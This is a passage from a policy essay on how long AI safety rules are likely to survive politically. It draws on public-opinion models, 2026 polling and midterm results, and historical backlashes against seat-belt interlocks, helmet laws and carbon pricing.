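Companies that already comply may also defend a rule, because repeal would help competitors that have not yet spent money on compliance. Their compliance staff have a personal interest in keeping the rule, though they rarely decide what the company lobbies for. Companies will probably support only rules that require what they already do. A developer that publishes a safety plan voluntarily loses little from a law requiring one, but it may still oppose a law that lets someone else judge the plan. It may also prefer one weak federal law to several stronger state ones.

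Outside audits, which Illinois now requires, are a good test because they give auditors a direct financial reason to support the rule. Congress created a similar requirement after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors to check listed companies' internal financial controls. Accounting firms earned a great deal from this work, and the requirement still applies to most large companies. But smaller companies complained about the cost, and Congress permanently exempted many of them in 2010. In 2012 it also exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years.

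AI auditors would start from a much weaker position. If ten frontier developers each spent $3 million a year on audits, the resulting $30 million market might support a few specialist firms but would not pay for much lobbying. Those firms would also depend on a handful of clients, some of whom might want the law repealed. Extending audits to every company that uses AI for important decisions would create a bigger industry to defend the rule but also give thousands of businesses a reason to oppose it, much as the laws of the 1970s did.

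It might be better to make the audits useful to more people without making more companies pay for them. Hospitals and banks could ask to see a developer's audit before buying its model, and insurers could use it to set premiums. If enough of them did, developers would have a commercial reason to keep getting audited, so repealing the law would save them less money.

Even then, the auditors' support would do more to preserve the audit requirement than to keep audits thorough. An auditor gets paid whether the audit is thorough or superficial, and a developer that chooses its own auditor may prefer a superficial one. Once both were used to superficial audits, they would share an interest in keeping the existing law and opposing a stricter one.

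## How public opinion moves and when lawmakers follow it

Most voters, unlike auditors, have no reason to keep up with an audit law every year. Legislators learn what these voters think largely from polls, and pollsters often ask whether the government should regulate AI more. People's answers depend partly on how much regulation they believe already exists, so support for more regulation can fall sharply after a law passes, even if nobody has turned against the law.

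### The public as a thermostat

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed a simple model of this in 1995. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a chosen setting and calls for heat only while the room is too cold. In Wlezien's model, the public treats policy in a similar way:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the amount of policy people ideally want, P is the amount they have now, and R is how much more they want, or how much less if R is negative.

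Suppose AI regulation is measured on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a total ban). The average voter wants a 7 and the law is at 3, so R is 4. Congress then passes a law that raises policy to 6, and R falls to 1, although the voter still wants a 7. Pollsters would find much less demand for new regulation, and journalists might report a backlash, even though nobody has changed their mind and repeal would move policy further from what voters want. If Congress had raised policy to 9 instead, R would be −2. Voters would then want less regulation but would still prefer the new law to the old one.

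Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about government spending, including defence. In 1980 more than half of the respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, thought the country spent too little on defence. President Reagan then increased the defence budget, and by the mid-1980s fewer than one in five thought so. The drop may not have been entirely thermostatic. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran had alarmed people in 1980, so the level of spending they wanted (P*) may also have fallen by the mid-1980s.

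People can respond to a policy only if they notice it. When Wlezien and Stuart Soroka later compared the United States, Britain and Canada, they found that the public responded more on prominent issues, and that federal systems weakened the response because several governments were acting at once. American AI policy is split between the states and Washington, and few voters could say what California's law requires. Voters may respond weakly to AI laws, or respond to what they think the government has done rather than what it did.

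With AI, the protection a law provides (P) can also fall without any change in the law. If models become more dangerous, a law that once provided a 6 might now provide only a 4. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who wanted more AI regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026, to 66%. They may have come to want more protection, or they may have felt they had less of it as AI advanced and the White House attacked state laws, and the poll results are consistent with either explanation.

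There is some evidence that people judge AI rules against the ones they think exist. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. It used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend on which others. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people considered the EU's rules adequate, as well as on their politics. This is compatible with the thermostatic model of public opinion, but a single survey can't show whether the public wants less regulation once it has been given more.

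The model can help interpret future polls. Suppose Congress passes a strong federal AI law in 2027, and the share of Americans who want more regulation drops from 66% to 45%. If most of the people who changed their answer now think regulation is about right, the law has probably satisfied them. If the share who want less has instead risen from 12% to 33%, the law may have gone further than many people wanted. Asking people whether they want to keep the law itself would be a better test. Even if the public was satisfied, lobbyists could still quote the drop out of context.

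### The issue-attention cycle and sudden disasters

The thermostat model describes what people want, but not how much they care. In a 1972 essay on the environment, the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. Experts worry about the problem before the public does. Then some dramatic event alarms people, who are briefly confident that the government can fix it. Their interest declines as they gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. After that, the issue gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

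Downs noted that the agencies and programmes created during the enthusiastic phase usually outlast it. This fits Freitas-Groff's explanation of why referendum results last.

AI might not follow the cycle closely. Downs thought it applied mainly to problems that most people don't suffer from directly, but AI may affect people's jobs, electricity bills and children, and new models keep it in the news. Attention to AI in general could stay high for years. The risk of an AI catastrophe fits Downs's description better because nobody has suffered such a catastrophe yet, so the public could lose interest in that risk while still arguing about electricity bills.

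A disaster can restart the cycle. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had been arguing over oil-spill liability for more than a decade, so it already had bills to work from when it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such disasters focusing events, and found that they do more to change policy when organised groups are ready to use them.

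An AI disaster would probably help the rules that looked relevant to it. A cyberattack might lead to mandatory testing for hacking abilities but do little for a law about chatbots and children. A disaster could also help cruder proposals, as the Fukushima nuclear accident strengthened calls to close reactors altogether. Advocates who want something more precise would be wise to draft a bill beforehand.

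### Where opinion on AI stood in late 2026

Other polls from the autumn of 2026 are consistent with Navigator's. In late September, a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters wanted new AI regulations (summarised in Political Wire, 2026, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*).

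Familiarity with AI does not seem to remove the demand for rules. Navigator Research, a polling project aligned with Democrats, found that majorities wanted more regulation, even among the heaviest AI users. Independent experts outside government and the industry were the group Americans most trusted to regulate AI, which is encouraging for laws that require outside audits.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. According to Ortutay and Sanders, only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Yet competition with China is President Trump's main argument against slowing AI down.

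Democratic and Republican voters differ more in how worried they are about AI than in whether they want it regulated. In Navigator's survey, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more regulation. In AP-NORC's, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were worried about the speed of AI development. On AI, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

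Still, someone who wants "more regulation" may be thinking of job losses or fake videos and have no opinion about incident reports.

### Two studies of what people want

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents compared pairs of imaginary proposals that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

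Prioritising safety over innovation had by far the largest effect, making people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. If the two versions appeared equally often, people chose the safety proposals about 56% of the time and the innovation ones about 44%. Government control and international rules had effects about a quarter as large. The preference for safety held for AI at work, in policing and in war. It was statistically significant in every country except China, where people also leaned towards safety.

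Lundgren and Tallberg also found that left-right ideology did not affect support for regulation or preferences about its design, which suggests that the issue had not yet become part of a wider ideological conflict. People who saw AI as riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly, so Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinion to change as people experience AI. If AI starts to seem safer, support for strict rules could weaken, and a safety law that prevents accidents might contribute to this by making the danger less visible.

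The experiment shows only how people choose between two short proposals when there is no campaign, no party endorsement and nothing to pay. A 12-point preference for safety is substantial, but a campaign could still change the result.

Opinion about AI can also change quickly. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Swiss adults before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. They surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, and asked both groups whether it was acceptable to use AI in seven kinds of decision and how much control humans should keep.

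The share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven scenarios. On average, people became less comfortable with AI even though they could now try it for themselves.

The researchers can't be sure that ChatGPT and its successors caused the change, because every Swiss resident lived through the same 17 months, leaving no comparison group. The questions were also about using AI, not regulating it. Someone who rejects AI in a hospital may want strict rules or a ban, or may only want to go to a different hospital. Still, opinion moved in the same direction as in the American polls, which suggests that wider use of AI does not automatically make the public want less protection from it.

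### Whether support survives an argument

A company that wanted to weaken an AI law would probably tell voters that the law costs too much, helps China or comes from the wrong party, not that safety is unimportant. A poll that mentions none of these arguments is likely to overstate how much support would remain after such a campaign.

One survey of two politically important states did include a trade-off. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio by Inquire, a firm run by a Republican pollster. In both states, 67% thought the US should pass reasonable safety measures even if it was not always first in the global AI race. About a quarter preferred to put innovation first, with fewer rules. Republicans also favoured safety measures, by 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio.

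The wording of the trade-off question probably raised support, because "reasonable" measures are hard to oppose and losing first place some of the time sounds less alarming than falling behind an adversary. The memo also did not disclose who paid for the poll. Still, government safety testing before release had 85% support in Iowa and 87% in Ohio when voters considered it by itself, so mentioning a trade-off may reduce support by nearly twenty points and still leave a large majority. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the questions differ in other ways too.

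A proper test would show the counterargument to a randomly chosen half of the sample and compare the answers. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used a similar design to test party cues in a 2019 study. They told some respondents that Donald Trump supported a policy and varied whether the policy was liberal or conservative. Many Republicans, especially those who knew less about politics, moved towards whichever position they were told Trump held.

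AI policy looks vulnerable to the same effect, because most people know little about it and have not heard a clear position from their party. Plautz and Marshall (2026) reported in *What do people know about data centers?* that opinions of data centers shifted when a Politico poll associated them with Trump. Later in the campaign, another Politico poll, covered in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, found that 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed building a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters.

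Cues from party leaders are therefore probably a bigger threat to AI rules than arguments about China. Most voters already rank competition with China below safety, but many have not yet heard their own party describe AI regulation as the other party's cause. If Republican leaders began to describe frontier audits as a Democratic project, the share of Republicans who want more regulation, now 61%, could fall quickly. Support among Democrats could also fall quickly if a Republican president signed a law they considered too friendly to the industry.

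### When lawmakers respond

Popular support often fails to produce a law. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy between 1935 and 1979. When both changed, they moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time, and more often when the change in opinion was large. But in many cases policy did not change. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips later examined 39 policies across the US states and found that state policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, and more often on issues that got more public attention.

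Gun control shows how wide the gap between public opinion and law can be. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, around nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun sales. In April 2013 a proposal to expand the checks won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Many supporters of the checks would not have changed their vote over the issue, while some opponents would have.

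Legislators also think about opinions that voters don't have yet. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that members of Congress consider whether an opponent could later blame them for a visible harm. A senator might know that few constituents have heard of an AI testing law but still hesitate to repeal it, because an opponent could use an accident the following year in a campaign advertisement. Fear of blame protects the law better against an open repeal vote than against an amendment that raises a threshold deep in a spending bill, because a vote for the amendment is hard to explain in a thirty-second advertisement.

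Support for AI rules should therefore matter most when the issue is prominent, the vote is public and voters can connect it to something they fear. AI came close to being a prominent issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026, which provide a test of how strongly voters felt about it.

### The November 2026 elections

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). CBS News (2026) also reported, in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

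In an October NBC poll, only 3% of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). This is compatible with the 56% result, because voters who rate issues one by one can call several of them major but can name only one as the most important. Many voters cared about data centers, but few put them above every other issue.

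Neither figure measures support for AI safety rules. Gage's summary refers to "AI and data centers", but CBS News and Reason describe the exit-poll results as being about physical AI data centers. A voter angry about an electricity bill would have had good reason to answer yes.

Local votes on data centers produced a clearer result. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, found that voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local contests. They approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

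Ohio accounted for 21 of the contests. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, listed five Ohio communities that banned data centers outright and four that banned those using more than 25 megawatts. These measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the places that voted were not a random sample. But a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centers, so the opposition extended beyond a few towns.

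An effect on who won is harder to find. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Democrats won nearly everywhere in 2026, including where AI was not prominent, and Gage warns that this makes it hard to isolate the effect of AI campaign spending. CBS News found that most Republican voters also opposed a data center in their area but still voted mostly for Republicans.

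Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Its explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer distinguished them. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the issue. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea that opposing AI reliably won votes.

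Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not seem to have been the deciding issue for voters, except in some local races and ballot measures. That looks right. He also thought strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely, because the Democrats' majorities would reduce their need to compromise and some Democrats had already called AI a priority. He expected Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, though he acknowledged that Trump might not sign it.

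These two conclusions are compatible. Lawmakers respond to what they think an election meant, and a new majority can pass laws on subjects that had little to do with its victory. But such a majority may have overestimated how much voters care about AI safety. Its law could then depend on the party's majority for protection, which Ragusa and Birkhead's research on repeal suggests is risky.

### Whether anger at AI helps safety rules

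Anger at data centers has made AI harder for politicians to ignore, which gives safety advocates an audience they did not have in 2024. A senator who has promised to stand up to AI companies needs something to vote for, and a testing bill is available. Anger also makes it politically risky to defend the industry in public. Hashim expects AI companies to tone down their opposition to regulation to avoid upsetting the new Congress.

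But frontier safety rules don't address most of what people are angry about. According to Reason, voters' main concern about data centers is that they could raise electricity prices. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes them as "a convenient proxy for major debates regarding the future", and connects the opposition to inequality and the political influence of technology billionaires. A legislature could answer many of these complaints by lowering electricity bills and raising taxes on technology companies, without considering whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

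Limits on data centers can partly be justified as safety measures, because training and running advanced AI requires a great deal of computing power. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data center capacity, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might welcome any delay. But local bans are a poor way to slow AI, since a company can build in another county or abroad. They also do nothing to check models companies have already trained.

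Under the thermostat model, a state ban on large data centers could also reduce residents' demand for more regulation before anyone has passed a testing law. Voters who don't follow policy closely may count any visible action as regulation of AI, so the ban may make them feel that the government has dealt with the problem. They would perceive a rise in P even though their protection against dangerous AI models had not changed.

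The groups that are angry at AI also want different things. Stanciuc reported that the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, was writing its own AI bill, while its president insisted that data centers would be built. Many of its members work in construction. A coalition of unions, local opponents of data centers and people worried about catastrophic risk might agree that AI companies have too much power but disagree about nearly every clause of a bill.

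Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect this pressure to divide the Democrats. They argue that voters in 2028 will judge the party on whether its AI policies have affected how they feel in their daily lives. That favours action on jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbots over auditing frontier models, because most people will never see the benefits of audits. Safety advocates may get their rules more easily by attaching them to these popular measures, but negotiators who need a compromise may drop the less visible provisions first.

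## When voters revolt against rules they feel

People are unlikely to complain about an audit of a frontier model if they never notice it. Other safety rules affect people when they drive, buy petrol or use their phones, and these can cause a backlash against the rules themselves.

### The seat-belt interlock

By the early 1970s every new American car had to have seat belts, but only 12 to 15% of people wore them. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wanted carmakers to install passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic belts, which protect people without any effort. The technology was at an early stage and the public resisted it, so from 1972 NHTSA let carmakers fit a flashing light and buzzer instead. Drivers got around the buzzer by knotting the belt or by fastening it and tucking it behind the seat.

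NHTSA required the interlock in response to these tricks. If a sensor detected someone in a front seat, the engine would not start until that person had pulled out or fastened the belt. The requirement took effect on August 15, 1973, for 1974 model-year cars. Carmakers could in principle have fitted passive restraints instead. But according to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a court had rejected NHTSA's test for those devices and left the interlock in place.

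NHTSA had barely tested how drivers would react to the seat belt interlock. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one study that the agency had funded beforehand, and it used rental cars. People wore belts on 56% of trips in cars with the interlock and about 50% in cars with only a buzzer, which was not a significant difference. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

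The interlock did much better on ordinary roads. Researchers who watched traffic at 138 sites found that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars with interlocks wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with buzzers. About four in ten drivers with interlocks were still unbelted, and many of them had presumably disabled the device. A study in 19 cities found that the benefit shrank over time as more owners disabled the interlock.

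Drivers hated the seat-belt interlock. Many found the belts clumsy and uncomfortable, and the sensors were so unreliable that a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Even someone moving a car a few yards up a driveway had to buckle up. The House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, even though supporters estimated that the interlock might save 10,000 lives a year. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* attributed the vote to the volume and vehemence of the mail Congress received. President Ford signed the ban in October 1974, about 14 months after the rule took effect. The White House's *Statement by the President* (1974) called the interlock an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual", though Ford also urged Americans to keep wearing their belts.

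The new law, the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, covered more than the interlock. It also stopped NHTSA from requiring a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for that limit, and an early test found belt use of 13.1% with the shorter reminder, against 12.8% in cars with no reminder. The law also gave Congress 60 days to veto any NHTSA rule requiring airbags, even though hardly any drivers had one.

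Yet the same law tightened other car safety rules. It required manufacturers to repair safety defects for free and doubled the maximum fine for a series of violations to $800,000. Motorists experienced the interlock as a government order but a recall as a free repair. Congress had turned against only the part of car safety regulation that annoyed its constituents.

### Airbags and seat-belt laws

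After the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's attempt to drop passive restraints, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new requirement in 1984. In writing it, her department tried to avoid another "interlock-type fiasco", according to a later Supreme Court opinion available on FindLaw.

Dole's rule let carmakers choose between airbags, automatic belts and other devices. The department had considered requiring airbags in every car but feared a backlash from people who thought they were dangerous. It also phased in the requirement over three years, from 10% of each company's new cars to all of them. This gave the industry time to fix problems before most drivers encountered the new equipment.

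The rule also allowed the passive-restraint requirement to lapse if states covering two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws by 1989, so carmakers lobbied hard for belt laws. They missed the target and had to install passive restraints anyway, but by 1992 belt laws covered 93% of Americans. The Transportation Research Board attributes the rise in belt use, from about 14% in 1984 to 75% in the early 2000s, largely to these laws and their well-publicised enforcement.

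Belt laws also tell people what to do every time they drive, but they outlasted the interlock. Voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska did repeal theirs in 1986, though both states passed new ones in the 1990s. A belt law is easier to live with than a car that won't start. Most states initially let police issue a ticket only if they had stopped the driver for something else. Belts had also become more comfortable, and as more people got into the habit of wearing them, fewer had reason to object.

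Drivers had to do even less with airbags. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection by two to one over measures that forced them to buckle up. Congress required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year. By April 2000 the government had confirmed 158 deaths caused by airbags, a far more serious complaint than an irritating buzzer. Regulators kept the requirement and redesigned the tests to make airbags safer.

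The seat-belt interlock rule lasted 14 months, and Congress has barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks for more than fifty years since. Congress lifted the restriction on buzzers in 2012 but left the interlock ban in place.

### Motorcycle helmets

A revolt can come from a small minority of voters. Motorcyclists, for example, undid helmet laws across much of the United States.

A 1966 law let the federal government withhold 10% of a state's highway construction money if the state had no approved safety programme. From 1967, that programme had to include a helmet law for all motorcycle riders, and by 1975, 47 states had one. The government was preparing to penalise the other three, California, Illinois and Utah, when Congress removed the penalty in 1976. By 1979, 27 states had repealed their laws or limited them to young riders, according to Livingston's *A Case for Helmet Use*. A review by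 GAO, Congress's audit office, *Motorcycle Helmet Laws Save Lives and Reduce Costs to Society* (1991), later put the total at 29.

Motorcycle deaths rose by 46% between 1976 and 1979, from 3,312 to 4,850, partly because motorcycles were becoming more popular. To isolate the effect of weaker helmet laws, *The repeal of helmet use laws and increased motorcyclist mortality* (Watson, Zador and Wilks, 1980) compared states that weakened their laws with nearby states that made no change. It used deaths in the unchanged states to predict how many riders would have died in the others if their laws had stayed the same. Actual deaths exceeded the prediction after 23 of the 26 law changes, typically by almost 40%.

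The GAO's review of 46 studies similarly found that death rates were generally 20 to 40% lower while a universal helmet law was in force. Nearly all riders wore helmets under such a law, compared with about half without one. *The human cost of allowing unhelmeted motorcycling in the United States* (Teoh, 2025) estimated that universal laws in every state would have prevented 22,058 deaths between 1976 and 2022, or 11% of all motorcyclist deaths.

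Despite this evidence, most of the laws did not come back. Several states restored theirs in the 1980s, and 24 had universal laws by May 1991, but only 17 did by 2025. Pennsylvania repealed its law in 2003 after 35 years. Riders who disliked helmets noticed the law on every trip, and riders formed groups to campaign against it, while the people it saved did not know that it had saved them. The GAO found that the public paid most of the cost of treating injured riders, but each taxpayer's share was too small to provoke a campaign for the laws.

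The number of helmet laws in 1975 was also a poor guide to support for them. Many states had passed them to protect their federal highway funding and dropped them soon after that funding was no longer at risk. State AI laws that depend on federal funding could be equally fragile.

### Carbon pricing in Australia and Canada

A rule that applies only to companies can still raise prices for voters. Australia's carbon price, which began in July 2012 at A$23 a tonne, applied directly to a few hundred large emitters, but power companies passed the cost on to households through higher electricity bills. Prime Minister Julia Gillard had said before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax under her government, so her opponents could campaign against a broken promise as well as higher bills. Tony Abbott promised to "axe the tax", won the 2013 election and got the repeal through Parliament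 in July 2014.

The government had compensated households through income tax cuts and higher pensions. Abbott kept most of that compensation after abolishing the carbon price. Voters could therefore get rid of the cost without losing the benefit, which removed one of the best reasons to defend the policy.

Canada tied the benefit more closely to the cost. From 2019 the federal government put a carbon charge on fuel in provinces without an adequate system of their own, and returned about 90% of the money to households there. The rebate did not depend on how much fuel a household bought, so people who used less could get back more than they paid. By 2024 the charge had reached C$80 a tonne, or about 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol, and a family of four in Ontario was due C$1,120 a year in rebates.

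The charge rose every April, and each increase gave its opponents a new occasion to attack it. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, adopted Abbott's slogan and led the polls for a long time. The Liberal government weakened its own case in 2023 by exempting home heating oil for three years, because people who heated with other fuels could reasonably ask why they still had to pay. In March 2025 Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as Liberal leader and prime minister. On his first day in office he moved to set the consumer charge to zero from April 1, which did not require a vote in Parliament. The Conservatives lost the election later in April, but the charge's opponents had already got their main demand.

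Carney kept carbon pricing for large industrial emitters. As with car safety in 1974, politicians removed the part voters noticed and kept the part that applied to companies.

### Why the rebates did not save the charge

Economists had hoped that rebates would make a carbon tax popular, since many households would gain money. Matto Mildenberger, Erick Lachapelle and colleagues tested this in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022). They interviewed the same Canadians five times, before and after Canada's carbon tax began, and also surveyed people in Switzerland, which returns part of its carbon tax revenue to residents.

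Many people in Switzerland and Canada did not know that they received a rebate, and those who knew tended to underestimate it. The way the money arrived probably contributed. Swiss residents got it as a deduction from their health insurance bills. Canadians at first claimed it on their annual tax returns, but they saw petrol prices every week.

The researchers then told some respondents how much they actually received in rebates. This raised support slightly in Switzerland but not in Canada, where it may have reduced support, especially among Conservative voters. People's views of the rebates depended more on their party than on whether they gained or lost money.

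So better publicity alone probably would not have saved the Canadian charge. The government began sending quarterly payments in 2022 and later gave them a clearer name, but by then many voters had already made up their minds. The study ended well before these changes, so it cannot show whether a payment that was more visible from the start would have worked.

### Why Washington State kept its carbon market

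In November 2024, Washington State voters decided whether to abolish the state's carbon market. Since January 2023, the market had required large polluters to obtain permits for their emissions, and the state spent the money it raised from selling them. Critics blamed the market for adding as much as 50 cents to a gallon of petrol. About 62% of voters chose to keep it.

Washington's Democratic lean is only part of the explanation. The market got a larger share of the vote than Kamala Harris, who won about 57% there, and the state's voters had rejected proposed carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018.

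The benefits were easier to see than in Canada. The ballot carried a warning that repeal would reduce funding for transport, clean air and other programmes. In the months before the vote, the state used some of the revenue to give many low- and middle-income households a $200 credit on their electricity bills. Tribes, unions, environmental groups and some large companies campaigned to keep the market and outspent their opponents. Permit prices had also fallen since 2023, which somewhat weakened the complaint about petrol.

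A simpler explanation is that people who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no. A no vote stopped the carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018 and kept the carbon market in 2024. But this cannot fully explain the results, because on the same day in 2024 voters narrowly approved a measure to protect access to natural gas. Many of them apparently wanted to keep both their gas stoves and a carbon market that paid for public projects.

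### What makes a revolt likely

These cases suggest four conditions that put a rule at risk: people encounter it often, they cannot see what they gain from it, politicians can easily attack it, and it is simple to remove. The interlock and Canada's consumer charge met all four. No condition is enough by itself. Seat-belt laws affect people on every trip, and a single vote could have ended Washington's carbon market, yet both survived.

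Party conflict does not seem necessary to overturn a rule either. The House voted against the interlock by about seven to one, whereas carbon pricing in Australia and Canada became a contest between party leaders. A rule that irritates people in every district may be overturned faster without party conflict, because no party defends it.

A handful of famous cases cannot show how often revolts happen, and plenty of annoying rules, such as airport security checks, have lasted for decades. Comparing rules within a single law gives better evidence, because the public mood and the legislators were the same. In both the 1974 car safety law and Canada's carbon pricing system, the government removed the burden on ordinary people but kept the duties on companies.

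### AI restrictions that users would notice

On these criteria, reporting duties on developers are among the AI rules safest from backlash. Users never deal with them, and the cost is too small to show up in prices. Even if developers passed on the full $30 million annual cost of the audit market imagined earlier, each of 500 million users would pay six cents a year.

Age and identity checks are much more exposed to voter backlash. A law that keeps children away from certain chatbots may require adults to prove their age, perhaps by uploading an identity document or a photo of their face. The GUARD Act, a bill US senators introduced in October 2025, would require AI companies to verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors.

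Britain has tried something similar for pornography and some other online content. When the Online Safety Act's age checks began in July 2025, downloads of virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply. More than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the Act. The government refused, and a YouGov poll found that about seven in ten Britons supported the checks, though far fewer expected them to work. Parents could see that the rule was meant to protect children, and anyone determined to avoid it could do so in minutes. But few politicians want to campaign for easier access to pornography. Checks on a chatbot used for work or homework would affect more people, who would be less embarrassed to object.

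The best-known user revolts over AI have been against companies, not laws. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many users liked for its warm manner. Some compared the loss to losing a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within about a day. Users complained again that September, when the company began sending some emotional conversations to a different, more cautious model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

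The dispute shows how attached people can become to a particular model and that a small number of them can make a company reconsider, but not that they could overturn a law. Legislators don't lose subscription revenue when users are angry, and 0.1% of users may be too few and too scattered to affect an election. Motorcyclists were also a minority, but they had clubs, shared a strong identity and kept campaigning for decades.

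Teenagers have even less political influence. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with the characters in November 2025, after parents sued. Many young users objected, but they could not vote, and a politician who took their side would have had to oppose their parents.

In an earlier case that did involve a government, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, criticised the order. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added privacy controls and an age check, so the dispute ended before a long campaign could develop. ChatGPT was also only four months old. People who now rely on AI every day at work would probably react more strongly to losing it for a month.

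Refused requests are harder to judge. Very few people will mind if a model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, but millions could be annoyed if it also refuses to help with chemistry homework or routine security work. Most users cannot tell whether a refusal comes from a law, a company's policy or a mistake by the model. Legislators may therefore escape blame at first, but a company can also blame the law for its own clumsy filters. Some frustrated users would switch to another model instead of complaining to Congress, much as drivers disconnected their interlocks, and this would reduce both the political pressure and the safety benefit.

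The same safety test is also likely to meet less public resistance before a model's release than after it. Users keep everything they already have if a government refuses to approve a new model, but they lose something they may depend on if it orders a company to withdraw one they have used for a year. The advantage of testing before release would be smaller if people in other countries could use the blocked model, because users at home would then see what they were missing.

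## Restrictions that the public kept in place for decades

Italy closed its nuclear plants, and European governments stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops. These restrictions lasted for decades, and governments have only recently begun to relax them. Unlike the seat-belt interlock, which annoyed drivers every day, the restrictions took away little that most people could see. Italians still had electricity, and Europeans could still buy maize.

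### Germany's nuclear exit

Hundreds of thousands of Germans marched against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Deutsche Welle's *Atomausstieg trotz Energiekrise* (2023), governments went on supporting nuclear power for decades, even after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The law changed only after the Greens, which had grown partly out of those protests, entered the federal government in 1998. A 2002 law banned new plants and let each existing one generate a fixed amount of electricity before closing, based on a working life of about 32 years.

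In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the lives of Germany's nuclear plants by 12 years on average. The extension was unpopular and lasted only a few months. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, Merkel took the oldest reactors offline, and in June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Most Germans approved, according to polls at the time.

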